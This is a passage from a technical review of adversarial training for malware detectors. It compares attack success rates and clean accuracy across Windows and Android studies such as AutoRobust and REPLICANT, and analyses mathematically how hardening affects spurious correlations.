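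The researchers built two detectors with this method. The two-class model separates malicious programs from harmless ones, and the multiclass model identifies the malware family. The multiclass model trained less smoothly, with temporary drops in clean accuracy. The researchers attribute these drops partly to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier while training on new data. Changing the proportion of original to altered reports greatly reduced the problem.

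### Attack success before and after hardening

The table shows attack success rates on the held-out reports. The gradient-based version, included for comparison, uses adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues.

| Model | Training | Attack success, 1,000 edits | Attack success, 2,000 edits | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class | Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Two-class | Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
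| Two-class | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
| Multiclass | Ordinary | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Multiclass | Gradient-based | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Multiclass | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

The ordinary detectors were easy to fool, often with as few as ten edits. Gradient-based training made little difference, except that it lowered the attack success rate by 8.4 percentage points for the two-class model with 2,000 edits. AutoRobust nearly eliminated successful attacks. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues write that after all 15 rounds the success rate on held-out reports is "always 0", but their table lists 1.6% and 0.5% with the 2,000-edit limit. This difference matters because a malware author can make more than 2,000 edits.

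The comparison somewhat favours AutoRobust because the final attacker used the same kinds of edits and the same explanation method as the attackers in training. Still, the gap is so large that there is little doubt that, for this detector and these edits, training on permitted edits protects far better than training on gradient changes.

It is less clear how much the agent's learning contributed. If ten edits are often enough to fool the ordinary detector, an attacker that picked permitted edits at random might also have succeeded, and the reports it produced might have worked for training too. *DRL4Sec Pitfalls*, a review of 66 security papers that use deep reinforcement learning, takes AutoRobust's environment as its case study of this problem, which it calls gain attribution.

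Clean accuracy held up well. The two-class model even gained 0.1 percentage points, or 26 programs if the test covered the entire collection. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suggest that the 15 extra rounds of training may explain the gain. The gradient-trained version gained just as much, which fits that explanation.

Antivirus companies worry more about false alarms than about overall accuracy, however. Bošanský and colleagues explain that if one layer of a product misses a malicious file, another may catch it, while a false alarm reaches the user immediately. They put the acceptable false-alarm rate at about 1 in 10,000. A clean accuracy of 99.1% could mean a rate of zero, if every error was a missed malicious file, or about 2.7%, if every error was a false alarm (0.9% divided by the harmless share of 32.8%, assuming the test set had the same mix as the collection). The entire collection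 has only 8,600 harmless programs, which would produce less than one false alarm on average at the acceptable rate, so it is too small to show whether hardening left the detector usable.

### The p-robustness theorem

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee for a fixed set of permitted edits and a maximum number of steps. The attacker receives a reward $R$ of 1 if it evades the detector within that limit and 0 otherwise. According to their theorem, the detector is robust with probability $p$, or $p$-robust, if and only if the best possible attacker has an expected reward of $1-p$.

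The proof is short, because the average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 equals the probability that it is 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1\cdot P(\text{evasion}) + 0\cdot P(\text{no evasion}) = P(\text{evasion})$$

If the best attacker evades the detector on 3% of reports, then $p$ is 0.97. The theorem is correct, but it is close to a definition of robustness, and using it requires knowing the success rate of the best possible attacker. An experiment measures only the success rate of the attacker the researchers trained.

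Write $A(\pi)$ for the success rate of an attacker who follows the strategy $\pi$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best strategy and $\hat\pi$ the trained one. Since no strategy beats the best,

$$A(\hat\pi)\ \le\ A(\pi^*) = 1-p \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p\ \le\ 1-A(\hat\pi)$$

A measured success rate of 1.6% thus shows that $p$ is at most 0.984, leaving aside sampling error. A success rate of 0% shows only that $p$ is at most 1, which is true of every detector. Because the experiment gives only an upper bound on $p$, it can prove that a detector is weak but not that it is strong.

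Tsingenopoulos and colleagues overlook this gap when they write that if an agent can't find a way to evade the detector, the necessary state is either unreachable or doesn't exist. This follows only if the agent would have found the state had it been reachable. They cite the policy gradient theorem to argue that the best strategy can be computed, but that theorem gives a direction in which to improve a strategy, and repeated improvements can end far from the best one.

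There are specific reasons to think that the trained agents fell short. The first is that they were not trained to maximise the reward in the theorem. Let $q_t$ be the detector's score for "malicious" after $t$ edits. Rewarding each fall in the score gives a total of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(q_{t-1}-q_t) = q_0-q_T$$

so only the starting and final scores count. Suppose one agent lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.6 on every report. It earns 0.4 per report and never evades the detector, because the label changes at 0.5. Another lowers the score to 0.4 on half of the reports and leaves the rest at 1.0. It earns an average of only 0.3 but evades the detector half the time. This reward favours the first agent, while the theorem's reward favours the second. Including the rise in the "harmless" score doubles both totals and leaves the order unchanged.

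A very confident detector also gives the agent little to learn from. After hardening, the average final score with 1,000 edits was 1.00, up from 0.31 for the ordinary two-class model. The edits may have had no effect, or they may have had an effect that didn't show in the score. The score is a probability computed from the log-odds, and it barely changes when the log-odds are high. For example, edits that lower the log-odds from 20 to 12 cover 40% of the distance to the point where the label changes, but they lower the probability by only about 0.000006. An agent rewarded for that drop would get almost no signal that it was making progress. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could use the log-odds instead.

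The 32 numbers also leave out information the agent needs. Replacing "the next file name" can have very different effects depending on which name is next, and some replacements involve random words. The proof assumes that each edit leads from one state to exactly one other, which isn't true of the states the agent sees.

The results give weak evidence that the agents were not optimal. An attacker with 2,000 edits can do everything that one with 1,000 can, so doubling the limit can't reduce the best possible attacker's success on the same reports. Yet the agents' success rate fell from 72.2% to 71.8% against the gradient-trained two-class model, and from 100% to 99.8% against the ordinary multiclass model. These differences are small and may be due to chance in which reports the agents attacked.

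The 0% is still useful evidence because a fairly capable automated attacker failed. The evidence would be stronger if several different attackers had also failed, especially one guided by gradients or log-odds and limited to permitted edits.

### Why the agent edited reports and not programs

During training, AutoRobust's agent edits the report without building an altered program, and the detector classifies the edited report. This took Tsingenopoulos and colleagues about 45 hours. They estimate that working with actual programs would have taken between 31,250 and 125,000 hours.

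The estimate matches a sandbox run of 150 seconds after every edit, with 50,000 to 200,000 edits in each of 15 rounds. That makes 750,000 to 3 million runs, which would take 3.6 to 14.3 years on one virtual machine. On the 12 virtual machines that Bošanský and colleagues had, the runs would have taken about three and a half to 14 months. Building the altered programs would take additional time.

The agent needs a score after every edit, but realism can be checked on finished reports alone. If each attempt used 1,000 edits, 50,000 edits would produce 50 finished reports, and one sandbox could run the corresponding programs in about two hours. In early rounds, when ten edits were often enough, there could be thousands of finished reports, but checking a random sample would be sufficient. The main obstacle is probably engineering a way to turn edited reports into working programs automatically.

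As a small check, the researchers modified the sandbox's monitoring software to change names while a program was running, then manually confirmed in a few runs that the malware still worked. This supports the claim that malware can tolerate consistent renaming, but it doesn't show that an altered program would produce the report the agent wrote.

Side effects are one reason why robustness to edited reports might not carry over to real programs. Code that creates a background service often looks up the Windows function for doing so, and that function may appear in another part of the report. AutoRobust searches for other mentions of an entry it has changed, but this search wouldn't add the function. If many altered reports contain such mismatches, the detector can learn to recognise them. It would then do very well against edited reports while remaining easier to fool with real programs.

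The replacement names could also reveal the edits. The published example includes a program renamed "marionette.exe" in a folder called "surgeproof". Harmless software rarely uses such names, so a detector trained on thousands of them, all labelled malicious, may learn to flag odd English words. This probably isn't the whole explanation for the low success rates, because the final agent could also use words from harmless reports. Testing the detector on altered programs with names chosen by someone else would help show whether it had learned this shortcut.

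### Three malware families and no network

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran the malware without a network connection for ethical and policy reasons, so they chose families that show their malicious behaviour offline. They acknowledge that some programs may still have shown only part of it. Malware that waits for instructions from a server, or downloads its main component after infection, may do very little in an offline sandbox. The report summary also has no category for network activity, so this version of the detector would get no data on it even if the sandbox were connected.

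The small number of families may also have made robustness easier to achieve. If nearly all programs in a family look up the same unusual combination of system functions, which the attacker can't hide, a detector can flag that combination and withstand every permitted edit. It would then have learned to recognise only those three families, and could miss an unedited program from a fourth. The researchers' analysis of model explanations is compatible with this, since system functions became the most important evidence for the hardened multiclass model. They also found an overlap of at most 2.5% between the families, but that doesn't measure how much programs vary within each family.

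Bošanský and colleagues gave their own model a harder test, although they did not attack it, by training it on programs detected before August 2019 and testing it on programs detected later. The data were reports on 48,976 malicious programs that had been allowed internet access, and the model had to name which of ten families each belonged to. Accuracy was 99.5% on the training data and 94.5% on the later programs. A version that used only static properties of the files scored well above 95% with a random split of the data, but at best about 63% with a split by date. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe a held-out test set but no split by date, so their clean accuracy of about 99% may be too optimistic for malware that appears after training.

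## How robustness carries over to new attackers, new capabilities and newer data

A hardened detector is useful only if it also withstands attackers it did not face in training. These attackers may search for evasions differently or find new ways to alter a program, and they will start from malware newer than the training data. *REPLICANT* provides the broadest evidence on these problems, with Android experiments on hardened versions of seven detectors.

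### Training against one attacker and testing against another

Two of the seven detectors, Drebin and Sec-SVM, are linear models, which add up feature weights. The others are a random forest and four neural networks. All seven use the same 10,000 features. The dataset contained 224,965 apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2024, about 10% of them malicious. The researchers trained each detector on apps from one year and attacked it with malware from the next two years. They did this for two training years and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

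The attackers disguised malware by inserting gadgets, which are pieces of working code from harmless apps. Both attackers had the same 3,143 gadgets and full access to the detector. One was APG, the attack that Pierazzi and colleagues had used against Drebin. It is a greedy attack that ranks the gadgets by how much each one lowers the detector's score and inserts them in that order. The other uses reinforcement learning to choose each gadget based on what the app already contains, with the drop in the score as its reward.

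Hardening followed the 15-round loop that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had developed for their antivirus model. The detector trained on every distinct example that had evaded it while an attacker was training. With a fixed amount of attacker training, the number of new examples fell sharply after five rounds, so the researchers doubled the amount every five rounds. They hardened a second copy of each detector against APG. The table shows attack success rates after the last round.

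| Detector | Trained against the learned attacker, attacked by it | Trained against the learned attacker, attacked by APG | Trained against APG, attacked by the learned attacker | Trained against APG, attacked by APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Sec-SVM (linear) | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin (network) | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
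| RAMDA (network) | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
| HCC (network) | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD (network) | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training against the learned attacker protected six of the seven detectors fairly well against both attacks. When the detectors were trained against APG instead, the learned attacker still succeeded against four of them more than three quarters of the time. The random forest shows the risk of testing with APG alone most clearly, since APG succeeded against it only 7.8% of the time, a tenth of the learned attacker's rate.

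The researchers attribute the difference to the variety of the training examples. APG is deterministic, so it uses the same small group of gadgets in each round, and the detector learns to resist those. The learned attacker contributes examples from its whole training run, including the early stages when its choices are still close to random, so the detector trains on many disguised versions of the same app.

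This would also explain why the linear Drebin model still failed against APG every time after 15 rounds of training against it. In a linear model, a gadget lowers the score by nearly the same amount whichever app it goes into, so APG's ranking of gadgets hardly changes from one app to the next. If each round exposed ten gadgets, 15 rounds would cover 150 of the 3,143 and leave the attacker nearly 3,000 others.

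Variety may not be the whole explanation, though. The learned attacker trained for longer as the rounds went on, and it probably supplied more examples as well as more varied ones. Hardening a third set of detectors with randomly chosen gadgets would have helped to separate these effects. The researchers used a random attacker as a control in their evasion experiments, but not for hardening. In those experiments, it did about as well as two published attacks.

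HCC is the exception to the general result. After training against the learned attacker, it still mislabelled 51.2% of the apps that APG altered. The learned attacker was also less successful than APG against the other hardened copy of HCC, so it may have been bad at finding this detector's weaknesses and therefore supplied poor training examples.

HCC also shows why a low success rate for one attacker can make a detector look more robust than it is. Both attackers had the same gadgets, so the best possible attacker would succeed at least as often as the better of the two. Taking the higher rate for each detector gives a mean of 16.6% after training against the learned attacker and 65.7% after training against APG. The gap is still wide, but the 9.9% figure was too low an estimate of the best possible attacker's success rate.

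### The cost on unaltered apps

The researchers measured performance on unaltered apps with the F1 score. It combines precision $P$, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, with recall $R$, the share of malicious apps that the detector flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the first month after training, hardening against the learned attacker lowered the seven detectors' mean F1 score from 80.4 to 74.8, and hardening against APG lowered it to 77.3. Three detectors account for more than 90% of the drop from hardening against the learned attacker. Sec-SVM fell from 78.7 to 60.8, DRMD from 76.8 to 65.9 and the linear Drebin model from 81.7 to 73.7. The random forest lost only 1.5 points and was the most robust of the seven.

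With hardening, the average F1 score over three years rose from 26.7 to 29.5. The researchers suggest that the attacked examples act as new malware variants and prepare the detector a little for later ones. Another possible explanation is that hardened detectors flag more apps of every kind. This would lower the score at first by causing false alarms, but raise it later, when an ordinary detector misses most malware. The F1 score alone can't distinguish these explanations.

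Both three-year averages are poor. If 10% of apps are malware, a detector that flagged every app would have a precision of 10%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 18.2%. Across all the feature sets in the study, detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 64% of the malware from 2022, 87% from 2023 and 95% from 2024, even without an evasion attack. The attack success rates exclude this missed malware because they cover only malicious apps that every detector caught before the attack.

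### Windows detectors that read raw bytes

How much protection adversarial training gives other kinds of detectors also depends on the attack used in training. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, studied neural networks that read the bytes of a Windows program directly. They used three attacks that keep the program working. One replaces instructions with equivalent ones, one moves blocks of code, and one changes or adds bytes in parts of the file that never run.

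Such attacks had been too slow for adversarial training. In earlier work, the instruction-replacing attack took an average of 4,424 seconds (about 74 minutes) per file. Lucas and colleagues made the attack code faster, trained on weaker versions of the attacks and spread the work over more than 140 processes on thirteen servers. These changes cut the time for one pass through the training data from several months to between one and ten days. Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) returned to the problem of slow attacks in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, because testing a hardened detector also requires many attacked files.

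When the test used the same type of attack as the training, the best results were large reductions in attack success:

| Attack | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Moving blocks of code | 90% | 5% |
| Replacing instructions | 26% | 6% |
| Changing bytes that never run | 84% | 30% |

Training on one attack also reduced the success of others by up to 65%, and a detector trained on all three came close to the best result against each. A defender who can run several attacks therefore has good reason to train on them together.

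Lucas and colleagues also applied the same kinds of code changes at random, without checking whether they raised the network's error. Training on the results gave no protection, much as random noise had failed to protect Goodfellow's digit classifier. So variety helps only if the examples also exploit the detector's weaknesses, as those from the learned Android attacker did.

The second experiment used an unrealistic attack that overwrites the most influential bytes, even if this breaks the program. Training on this attack gave some protection against all three realistic attacks. This result resembles the partial success of unrealistic training on PDF files more than its failure on Windows malware in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

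The attacks work only on unpacked 32-bit programs that a standard tool can disassemble. Much malware is packed, so a product would need to run a good unpacker before a detector like this one.

### Data, features and model

The attack used in training is only one of the choices that determine whether hardening works. To see how these choices interact, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) spent more than six months training over 1,000 Android malware detectors for *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*. The detectors used different combinations of two datasets, two feature sets and three kinds of model (linear, decision tree and neural network). Trying every combination of settings would have required nearly 27,000 detectors.

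One feature set was Drebin's, which is large and mostly zeros for any given app. The other was a compact set developed for the RAMDA detector, with 379 features in the version *REPLICANT* used. Bostani and colleagues tested with two realistic attacks. The first is greedy and uses full knowledge of the model, like APG. The second, EvadeDroid, uses no knowledge of the model and inserts pieces of code at random, keeping those that help.

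On the Drebin features, training against realistic attacks often protected a detector only from the attack used in training. For the neural network, training against the greedy attack raised robust accuracy by 63.6% against that attack but by only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training against an unrealistic attack on the feature vectors worked much better overall, with gains of 59.3% against the greedy attack and 48.4% against EvadeDroid.

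Protection carried over more easily on the compact features. A linear model trained against EvadeDroid gained 31.7% against the greedy attack, compared with 0.5% on the Drebin features. Bostani and colleagues counted how often each feature changed during training and during the test attack. In the compact-feature networks where protection carried over, the same features were often important in both. Two attacks are more likely to change the same features when there are only a few hundred of them.

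The choice of model mattered most for performance on unaltered apps. With a limit of 100 changed features, the linear model's F1 score on the Drebin features fell from 86.1 to 72.6 after PGD training and to 85.1 after realistic training. The neural network's score rose slightly with either kind of training at a limit of 50. Bostani and colleagues therefore advise against adversarial training for linear models unless the attack is mild, and prefer deep networks.

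The results in *REPLICANT* complicate this advice. There, too, a linear model gained nothing from training against a greedy attack, but training the same model against the learned attacker cut APG's success to about 10%. Linear models probably seemed to benefit so little partly because the attack used to train them was weak. In both studies, adversarial training also worsened performance on unaltered apps.

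To compare detectors that start from different levels, Bostani and colleagues measure how much of the possible improvement training achieved. If robust accuracy under a given attack is $R_v$ percent before hardening and $R_h$ percent afterwards, the relative gain is

$$R_{\text{rel}}=\frac{R_h-R_v}{100-R_v}\times 100$$

A detector that goes from 80% to 90% and one that goes from 20% to 60% both have a relative gain of 50%. Without this correction, training could look more effective than it was because the detector was already hard to evade.

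They also found that an attacker with less knowledge of the model can be more dangerous. In most of their tests on Drebin features, networks hardened with PGD were less robust against EvadeDroid than against the greedy attack, which had full access to the model. The argument for training against an attacker with full access still holds, because it applies only to attackers permitted the same changes, and these two attacks insert different code. A greedy search can also miss good combinations.

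A weakness of this study is that Bostani and colleagues fixed the random seed to avoid repeating so many training runs, so we can't tell how much the results depend on chance. When they raised the limit on changed features from 50 to 55 and then to 60, a decision tree's robust accuracy fell from 58.1% to 18.8%, then rose to 49.2%. The drop could be a real effect of the limit or an accident of one run.

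### When the attacker gains new capabilities

In the *REPLICANT* experiments described so far, the Android attackers used only gadgets that the defender also had. To see what happens when attackers find new ones, the researchers hardened the detectors with half of the gadgets. They then tested the detectors against attackers who started with the same half and gained another tenth of the full set at a time until they had all of it.

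With equal sets, the results were much like those of the main experiment. The learned attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors trained on its own kind of examples and 49.5% against those trained on APG's. With the full set, twice as large as the one used in training, it succeeded 91.3% and 96.1% of the time, respectively. Training against the learned attacker remained better throughout, but its advantage shrank to about five percentage points with the full set.

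The 91.3% is best compared with the 9.9% for detectors hardened with every gadget, because the attacker had the same gadgets in both cases. The only difference was whether the defender had trained on all of them.

A linear detector with made-up weights shows how this can happen. Suppose a malicious app scores 3, any score above zero counts as malicious, and each of ten gadgets lowers the score by 0.7. Any five gadgets are enough to evade the detector, since $3-5\times0.7=-0.5$. Training with five of the gadgets may reduce the effect of those five to zero, but the attacker can use the other five and again reach −0.5. Retraining can also make the unused gadgets more effective, because the detector still has to recognise harmless apps and may rely more on the remaining features.

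Doubling the set of gadgets is a severe test. A real attacker's set may grow more slowly, and a defender can collect gadgets as easily as an attacker can because they come from public apps. But every gadget in these experiments only adds code, so training on more of them would not prepare a detector for an attacker who removes or rewrites parts of the malware.

### Updating a detector without losing its robustness

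Because malware changes quickly, a deployed detector needs regular retraining on new apps. Analysts can label only some of them, so defenders often use active learning, which uses the detector's own predictions to help choose which apps to label. In *REPLICANT*, the monthly update used the 400 apps the detector was least certain about. Labelling an app that the detector already classifies confidently is usually less informative, since its prediction is often correct.

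The researchers compared five ways of maintaining a detector over three years. The attack success rates are for two learned attackers, one with full access to a detector and one with access only to labels.

| Detector | F1 score over three years | Attack success, full access | Attack success, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary, active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
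| Hardened, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardened, active learning with attacked examples | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled the F1 score but gave almost no protection from attack. When the researchers applied it to hardened detectors, the success rate of the attacker with full access rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. The monthly updates contained new apps but no newly attacked ones. Features that often appear in harmless apps help classify the new apps, so retraining can restore the weight that hardening took from those features.

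The last row shows a simple remedy. Each month, the researchers ran one round of the learned attack on the newly collected malware and added the successful examples to the update. This kept the attack success rate at 0.6% and lowered F1 by less than one point compared with ordinary active learning.

However, the attackers in this experiment learned their tactics once, in the detector's original training period, and did not adapt as the detector changed. Adaptation matters because the fixed attacker with full access succeeded against hardened detectors only 0.1% of the time (third row), while attackers that trained against the hardened detectors in the main experiment succeeded 9.9% of the time. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had trained new agents in every round for this reason.

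The high attack success rates in the table are therefore more reliable evidence than the low ones. If outdated tactics work 19.4% of the time after ordinary updates, a retrained attacker would presumably do at least as well. The 0.6% success rate shows that the updated detectors still resisted the old tactics, but they might be vulnerable to new ones.

### A Windows detector that adapts every month

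Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, avoided this problem by running their attacks again on each updated model. Their detector, AdvDA, converts a Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. It trains on labelled files from March to May 2024 and 500 labelled files from the most recent month. During training, a second network is trained to predict from the detector's internal features whether a file is old or new. The detector learns features that make this prediction difficult, so that what it learns from older malware also applies to newer malware.

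One study updated a detector five times and tested each version on the following month's malware. In most of these months, 40% to 50% of the malware families were new. The study used two attacks, PGD and MalGuise. PGD changes the pixels of an image representing the program, which usually produces an image that matches no working program. MalGuise alters the program itself while preserving what it does, and uses only the detector's scores.

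Li and colleagues hardened the detector against each attack in turn. In some versions they attacked only the new month's files, and in others the old files as well. The PGD limits are on a 0–255 scale. The last two columns give the share of unaltered malware the detector caught and the hours of computation per update.

| Hardening | PGD success, limit 2 | PGD success, limit 8 | MalGuise success | Malware caught | Hours |
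|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD with limit 2, old and new files | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| PGD with limit 8, old and new files | 1.2% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Detectors trained on MalGuise's files failed completely against PGD, and PGD training made no consistent difference against MalGuise. The second result matters more in practice because only MalGuise produces programs that can run.

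The PGD results also repeat the pattern from the Android experiment with new gadgets. A detector hardened against changes of up to 2 per pixel held up well at that limit but failed 75.9% of the time when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8. Training with the larger limit solved most of this problem but lowered the share of malware the detector caught by nine percentage points.

For MalGuise, attacking only the new files was enough, just as attacking each month's new malware worked in *REPLICANT*. Attacking the old files too took 24 times as long and more than halved the share of malware that the detector caught. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in detection to MalGuise's changes, which are specific to each program and don't generalize. Another likely cause is that the altered files replaced the originals in the training data, so the detector may have seen too little ordinary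 malware. Training on both versions of each file would test this.

The evidence on MalGuise is fairly limited. The attack evaded even the unprotected detector only 12.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points across months. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different network, which reads bytes directly. Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught, so that they could compare the versions on equal terms. This left between 54 and 541 files per test, which were the easiest to detect.

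They propose running one detector hardened against PGD and another hardened against MalGuise, and flagging a file if either one flags it. An attacker would then have to evade both with the same file. False alarms would also add up, so two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless files could together flag as many as 2%.

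## When adversarial training removes spurious correlations and when it strengthens them

Adversarial training may make a detector more reliable, less reliable or have no effect when a shortcut stops predicting the label. The effect depends mostly on which features the training attack is allowed to change, and by how much.

### Altered examples as counterfactuals

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way of generating counterfactuals, which are versions of an example that differ in some respect but keep the same label. A detector may rely on a file name that many malicious programs share. When the attack replaces that name, the program stays malicious, and the detector has a high loss on it. Training lowers this loss by moving weight to other evidence. After many such edits, the malicious programs in the training data have many different file names, so the name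 predicts very little.

The defender doesn't have to know that the detector uses this file name, because the attack searches for whichever permitted change hurts the detector most. An expert only has to list the changes that leave a program's malicious behaviour intact, instead of judging every suspicious feature separately. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that training should cover every change a real attacker could make and no others.

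The argument applies to any feature an attacker can change. These features may include relevant ones, such as the speed of ransomware's encryption, and may exclude spurious ones, such as the outdated system function.

### The two-feature detector after hardening

In the two-feature example, malicious programs average 1 on the core feature and 2 on the shortcut, harmless ones average −1 and −2, and the noise has variance 1. A linear detector computes $w_c c + w_s s$ and labels a program malicious if the result is above zero. We only need to compare linear detectors because the best classifier against an attack on two normally distributed classes is linear, according to *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021).

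Let the attacker shift the shortcut by up to $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong class, for malicious and harmless programs alike. If $w_s$ is positive, this lowers the average score of malicious programs by $\varepsilon w_s$ and leaves the noise unchanged. Robust accuracy is therefore

$$\Phi\left(\frac{w_c+(2-\varepsilon)\,w_s}{\sqrt{w_c^2+w_s^2}}\right)$$

The fraction is largest when the weights are in the ratio $1:(2-\varepsilon)$, so with $\varepsilon=1$ the best weights are 1:1. With a shift of 2 or more, a positive weight on the shortcut does not improve robust accuracy, and a negative weight lets the attacker lower it by shifting the shortcut the other way. An attacker who can shift the shortcut by 3 therefore drives its weight to zero. Cross-entropy gives the same ratios because the amount of noise in the score is the same for all weight vectors of a given length, so a higher average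 score always means a lower loss.

Now suppose the attacker can move both features, as long as the total Euclidean distance is at most $r$. The most damaging change goes directly against the weights and lowers the score by $r\sqrt{w_c^2+w_s^2}$. Robust accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{w_c+2w_s}{\sqrt{w_c^2+w_s^2}}-r\right)$$

The attack subtracts the same $r$ whatever the weights are, so the best ratio is still 1:2, as in ordinary training. (This holds up to $r=\sqrt5$, beyond which no detector does better than guessing.)

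A third attacker can move each feature separately by up to $\varepsilon$, as PGD does with pixels. The score then falls by $\varepsilon(w_c+w_s)$ for positive weights, and the best ratio $w_c:w_s$ is $(1-\varepsilon):(2-\varepsilon)$, with negative values replaced by zero. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) gives the general form of this rule, which shrinks every class mean by the same amount. The core feature has the smaller mean, so it loses a larger share of its weight. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the ratio is 1:3, and at $\varepsilon=1$ the detector ignores the core feature.

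The table shows how these detectors do when nobody is attacking.

| Attack used in training | Weights, core : shortcut | Collected data | Shortcut stops predicting | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1:2 | 98.7% | 67.3% | 9.0% |
| Shortcut shifted by up to 3 | 1:0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Shortcut shifted by up to 1 | 1:1 | 98.3% | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| Both features, Euclidean distance below $\sqrt5$ | 1:2 | 98.7% | 67.3% | 9.0% |
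| Each feature shifted by up to 0.5 | 1:3 | 98.7% | 62.4% | 5.7% |
| Each feature shifted by up to 1 | 0:1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2.3% |

Robust accuracy is a poor guide to how much a detector still relies on the shortcut. The 1:1 detector's accuracy is 92.1% ($\Phi(2/\sqrt2)$) under the attack it trained against, but only 24% on reversed data.

Real malware authors don't attack harmless programs, which makes shortcuts harder to remove. If the attacker shifts the shortcut by 3 for malicious programs only, their average on it falls from 2 to −1, while harmless programs stay at −2. The shortcut still separates the classes by 1 and the core feature separates them by 2, so the best detector gives the core feature twice the weight of the shortcut. On reversed data, this detector would be right only half the time. The shortcut's weight reaches zero once the attacker can shift it by 4, because malicious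 programs then match harmless ones on that feature. An attacker can shift a file name this far by replacing it completely.

### How an attack can make a shortcut attractive

Moayeri and colleagues analysed a linear setting in which adversarial training makes the model use a shortcut that ordinary training would ignore. The model predicts a number $y$, which is a weighted sum of core features plus noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but contain no further information about $y$. With enough data, ordinary training therefore gives them a weight of zero.

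They proved that the expected loss under the worst attack of size $\epsilon$ is

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\left(c_1\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\right)^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of weights, $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the mean squared error without an attack, $c_1$ is about 0.80 and $c_2$ about 0.36. The subscript $p$ names the norm that limits the attack, and $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is how far an attack of size 1 can move the prediction. Training therefore balances ordinary error against this sensitivity, which the three norms define differently:

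- An $L_1$ limit applies to the sum of all changes. The attacker spends everything on the feature with the largest weight, so the sensitivity is that weight.
- An $L_2$ limit applies to the Euclidean distance, and the sensitivity is the Euclidean length of the weight vector.
- An $L_\infty$ limit applies to each feature separately. The attacker can change all of them at once, and the sensitivity is the sum of the absolute weights.

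Suppose, for example, that $y$ is nearly equal to a single core feature and the shortcut is nearly a copy of that feature. The model can use either feature or a mixture with almost no loss of accuracy, so which it uses depends on the sensitivity.

| Weights | $L_1$ attack moves prediction by | $L_2$ attack | $L_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature 1, shortcut 0 | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |
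| Core feature ½, shortcut ½ | $0.5\,\epsilon$ | $0.71\,\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |
| Core feature 0, shortcut ⅓ (shortcut on a scale three times as large) | $0.33\,\epsilon$ | $0.33\,\epsilon$ | $0.33\,\epsilon$ |

Under $L_1$ and $L_2$, spreading the weight over both features forces the attacker to spread the attack too. Under $L_\infty$ this doesn't help, because the attacker can change both features by the full budget. Adversarial training favors a shortcut with a larger scale under every norm, because the same attack is small compared with the shortcut's natural variation.

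Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance on the spurious features by their share of the squared weights, which grew with the size of the attack under $L_1$ and $L_2$. In further $L_1$ simulations, this share levelled off at the proportion of features that were spurious, which would be 60% for three features out of five. Under $L_\infty$, the model did not use the spurious features until the researchers scaled them up. When they broke the spurious correlations, models that used all the features were consistently more vulnerable than models limited to the core ones.

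In the two-feature example, by contrast, the Euclidean attack left the ratio of weights unchanged. The results differ because the shortcut in that example provides independent evidence about the label, so ordinary training already uses it heavily. In both cases, training against an attacker who can change the core feature does not push the classifier to favor that feature over the shortcut.

The theorem covers only features that occupy separate parts of the input. Moayeri and colleagues point out that a shortcut such as colour can overlap with the object. They also analysed the expected loss, so the result doesn't cover training on limited data.

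### Backgrounds in photographs

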